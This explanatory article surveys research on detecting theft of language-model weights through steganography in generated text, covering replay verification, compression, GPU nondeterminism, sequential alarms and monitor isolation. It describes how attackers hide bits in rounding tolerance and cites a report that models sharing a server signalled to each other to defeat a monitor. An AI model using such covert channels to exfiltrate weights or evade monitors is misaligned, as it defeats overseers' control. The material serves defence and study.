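At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program called the sampler uses these probabilities to pick one at random. Several tokens would usually read well, so an intruder who controls the sampler could choose among them to encode stolen data. An accomplice with an ordinary account would then receive the data in normal-looking replies. Hiding a message inside an innocent one is called steganography.

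*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, notes that a careful attacker can avoid the strange patterns or improbable wording that a provider might search for in its outgoing text. It also cites a 2002 theorem showing that, if ordinary cryptography works, then for any efficient test of the text there is a way to hide data that the test flags hardly more often than it flags text with no hidden data.

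Rinberg and colleagues therefore compare each answer with what the model should have written. The sampler computes its random choices from a number called the seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should give the same tokens. The provider logs all three with the answer, and a separate verification server checks a random sample. It feeds the prompt and the logged answer through the model in one pass, as in prefill, and works out which token the sampler should have picked at every position. Prefill typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as decode, so the check takes fairly little compute. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

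The paper defines security through a game. An attacker inside the server receives n random bits, which stand in for the weights, and produces an answer. A checker called the warden flags the answer or lets it through. If it goes through, an accomplice outside tries to recover all n bits. The warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and if, for every attacker,

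$$\Pr[\text{all } n \text{ bits recovered}] - 2^{-n} \le \varepsilon ,$$

where 2 to the power of −n is the chance of guessing them.

The practical result is a speed limit. If the warden would accept any token in a set A_t at position t, an unflagged answer can carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

hidden bits. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an unchecked token can carry about 17 bits. If the warden accepts a single token at 98 per cent of positions and two at the rest, which is roughly how often honest replays left room for doubt, the average falls to 0.02 bits. The measured limit was looser, because a warden that strict would flag too many honest answers. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5 per cent of the unchecked capacity.

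The paper applies this to a model of one terabyte on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day:

$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{1{,}000\ \text{GB per day}} = 1\ \text{day}, \qquad \frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{0.005 \times 1{,}000\ \text{GB per day}} = 200\ \text{days}.$$

The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means 1,000 gigabits, or 125 gigabytes. At that rate, the two times would be 8 and 1,600 days, so the example works only if the unit is gigabytes.

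The false-positive rate is harder to determine because the abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, and the introduction as 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. The rate is per token, so if errors were independent, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token at the lower rate and more than 99 per cent at the higher one. A security team could investigate a sample of the flagged answers at the lower rate, but would learn nothing from alarms on nearly every answer.

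The guarantee also assumes that the verification server is uncompromised, that the log is complete, and that the attacker can't choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. The proof doesn't cover side channels or deliberate delays, so Rinberg and colleagues also recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding their length. A matching replay shows only that the text came from the model, so the replay would still match if the model had learned to give away secrets.

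### Compression shortens the theft

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) studied how small a stolen copy of a model could be. A provider's compressed model has to run fast and well straight away, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

The researchers compressed a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A 7-billion-parameter model that received much less repair training fell further, from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits per weight. The paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression is weaker because, for the largest model, the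 researchers measured how closely the compressed weights resembled the originals but did not fully test how well the model worked.

They estimate the time needed for a theft, in days, as

$$T = \frac{M c}{E N s},$$

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the data sent to each user per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of the traffic that can hide data. They assume 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts, 32-fold compression and a share of one tenth. With those values, the formula gives the following times.

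| What the service sends | Uncompressed weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |

The paper's summary that compression cuts a theft "from months to days" therefore fits a service that also sends images. For text alone, compression cuts the time from 16 years to six months. The researchers guess that the provider has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day. If so, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing the text-only theft from 0.2 to 83 per cent. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a busier thief is easier to notice.

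In the one-terabyte example, 14-fold compression would shorten the 200 days to about two weeks. Replay would still slow the thief by the same factor, but the provider would have much less time to respond. The 200-fold figure also somewhat overstates the benefit of replay, because it assumes that without replay, a thief could fill all the traffic with stolen data. If natural-looking text leaves room for only a tenth of that, as Brown and colleagues assume, replay slows the theft about 20-fold.

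Brown and colleagues tried to make the weights harder to steal by giving the model extra training to resist compression, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use, which can help a company trace a theft but not prevent it. Adding the watermark takes a tenth of a second, and it survived further ordinary training, though they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. A provider can also keep the servers that hold the language model apart from those that produce images and video, so that the language model's servers need to send out only text.

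### Why an honest replay doesn't match exactly

A replay is a much weaker check than it would be if honest answers always matched. They can differ because computers round numbers, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

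*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on other customers' requests. When a GPU has only one request to process, much of it is idle, so the software may divide a sum among several units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With a larger batch, every unit is busy and each may compute a whole sum from left to right. Another customer's request can therefore change the last digits of a user's calculation. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token.

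*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt with no random sampling, gave 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and collected every opening that appeared. About 95 per cent of these openings had only one continuation. On their own server, where they controlled the load, the figure for a small Llama model was 99.8 per cent.

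The verifier therefore has to accept some tokens that differ from its own choice, and an attacker can hide data in that tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring how far the claimed token scored below the verifier's choice. In their tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched, and when they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. Averaged over 300 tokens, the score almost perfectly identified a model secretly reduced to 4 bits per weight. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. A cryptographic proof of correct inference would need no such tolerance, but one system they cite took about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

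Batch-invariant computation always adds numbers in the same order, so a request's output no longer depends on its neighbours in the batch. If every replay then matched exactly, the warden could accept only one token per position, and the text could carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits of hidden data at each position. Batch-invariant computation is slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, it lengthened one decode step for 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds and cut throughput by up to 74 per cent across their workloads. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56 per cent drop when just one of 11 requests needed repeatable output, since the whole batch had to use the slower method.

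The performance loss depends a lot on the engineering. Zhao and colleagues' alternative processes each prompt alone and fills every decode batch up to a fixed size, which brought the step down to 32.6 milliseconds. It suits busy servers, because with few requests most of the batch is filler. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, checks it with a repeatable calculation and goes back if the two differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, describes purpose-built batch-invariant software with "minimal performance overhead". The 74 per cent loss probably reflects the tools available to most operators in mid-2026 rather than an unavoidable loss.

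Turning on a batch-invariant setting may not make replays exact. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens and counted a match only if every bit agreed. One test compared decode with prefill, as a replay does. vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 384 cases on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in only 5 or 192 of 384 on a small Gemma model, depending on the attention software. Most such differences are too small to change a token, but any of them prevents the verifier from requiring exact equality. Vosti, their own engine, matched in every test and comes with a machine-checked proof. It was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode at decode but slower than ordinary serving.

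### An alarm that can run for months

A thief who works slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer to be detected, so the provider has to add up evidence over time. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work, because even a small false-alarm rate eventually produces a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long it runs.

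It works like a gambler who bets that the server is cheating. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and after each answer j the test multiplies that money by

$$1 + \lambda_j (A_j - q).$$

A_j is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. A mismatch is suspicious when the expected token should have won by a clear margin, because rounding can't easily explain it. The value q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch, and λ_j is the size of the bet, fixed before the answer is examined. If q is 0.1 and λ_j is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the money by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server with suspicious mismatches in 10 per cent of answers, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the share rises to half, the money typically grows by 50 per cent per answer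 and passes 200 after about 13 answers.

An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) chance of ever turning one unit into 200. The researchers allow another 0.5 per cent for having underestimated q, which gives the 1 per cent total. In practice, they run seven such bets with different margins and average them.

The tests covered four models and two kinds of attacker. One attacker doesn't know the seed and so can't tell which mismatches will look benign. The other knows the seed and sends data only where rounding could explain the mismatch. The last column is for the highest rate tested, 0.03 to 0.05 hidden bits per token.

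| Model | Honest answers with any mismatch | Median answers until alarm, seed unknown | Attacks caught within 250 answers, seed known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% |

The bottom two are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest answers contained more mismatches with clear margins. This may be because small rounding differences change which experts the model uses, but four models are too few to confirm it. The results are a good reason to keep the seed away from the machine that writes the answers.

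The test raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs per model, although all the runs for a model drew on the same 250 honest answers. An earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues, which labels single tokens as dangerous, raised an alarm on at least 98 per cent of honest runs. That comparison is a little harsh on the earlier rule, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues triggered the alarm at the first token labelled dangerous, while the original paper let providers decide how to combine the labels.

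The 1 per cent guarantee holds only while prompts, hardware and software stay similar to those in the calibration period. The provider must also know that the server was clean during that period. A service that updates its software every week would have to recalibrate after each update, or at least check that nothing relevant had changed.

Replay is a reasonable defence for weights but a poor one for small secrets such as encryption keys. In the undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 250 answers contained about 70,000 tokens and had room for about 2,100 hidden bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys. At the same rate per token, stealing one terabyte of uncompressed weights would take about 22 years, even if the thief controlled a service that generates a trillion tokens a month. Providers should therefore keep keys off the inference server where they can.

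### Keeping the monitor separate

Many monitors are language models, and it is cheapest to run them on the same server as the models they monitor. Containers and network rules stop programs from opening each other's files or connections, but the programs still share the hardware. According to EconoTimes' *Shared vLLM Server Let 354 Simulated Attacks Bypass an AI Monitor* (2026), researchers Niranjan Deshpande and David Africa found in November 2026 that models on a shared server could signal to each other and defeat a monitor.

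The most complete remedy is to run the monitor on separate servers, where it shares no batch, queue or cache with the model. The provider pays for machines that may sometimes stand idle, but nobody is waiting for a replay server's results, so it can use slow, simple code that is easier to review. It needs to send out little more than a verdict, so the provider can tightly restrict its outgoing traffic. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it in a trusted execution environment, nearly cut off from the network, or having independent teams run several such servers. If an intruder may already have altered the current software, the server can use a version from before the break-in.

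A provider that can't afford separate machines can give the monitor its own cache, for instance with its own salt, and turn on batch-invariant computation. vLLM offers both settings, but neither is on by default. They are weaker than physical separation because the requests still share a queue, and batch-invariant computation protects the words of an answer but not its timing. Because of the mismatches that Qin and colleagues found, an operator should also test batch-invariant computation on the model it runs.

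### Monitoring conversations nobody may read

Monitoring conflicts with private inference, which exists to keep the provider from reading what customers write. A provider that replays answers has to store the prompts, and one that looks for people planning crimes has to examine their conversations. Customers who choose private inference because they worry about rogue employees or data breaches have good reason not to want every conversation logged on another server. But if nobody checks the conversations, people planning crimes get the same privacy as legitimate customers such as hospitals.

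One proposal is to put the monitor inside the protected environment, where the attested code could include a classifier that outputs only a warning. OpenAI's companion system for abuse detection, mentioned earlier, also keeps the content from staff. Customers would know which monitor processes their conversations, provided its code was public or a trusted auditor had reviewed it. But publishing a classifier lets abusers test wording against it until they find some that passes. A private audit avoids this but requires customers to trust the auditor.

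Running the monitor inside the same protected machine as the model also raises a difficulty, because the two share hardware. A second protected machine would solve this, but it would require more hardware and another set of attestations to check. The replay server could also run in a protected machine, where it would receive the encrypted log, check a sample and delete the text. Rinberg and colleagues propose protected hardware mainly to keep intruders from tampering with the check, but it would also prevent staff from reading the conversations.

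They separately propose a way to decide which users to investigate. The provider replaces each user's identity with a code that changes after a short period, and counts suspicious tokens per code. Staff look more closely only if a count passes a set limit. This protects most users from scrutiny, but the count restarts each period, so a thief who leaks slowly can stay under the limit. The sequential test, by contrast, has to accumulate evidence over a long time. A provider could run that test on each server instead of each user, which would reveal a compromised machine without building up a file on any customer.

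Rinberg and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by slowing the user's traffic, isolating the machine, or asking the user for an explanation, none of which requires reading the conversation. A provider can often handle a suspected leak of weights this way, because it can take a server out of service and inspect its software. Suspected abuse is harder to handle, because the provider may need the rest of the conversation to tell whether a question about a poison comes from a toxicologist or a poisoner. A provider that promises never to read conversations must either act on the classifier's output alone or take no action.
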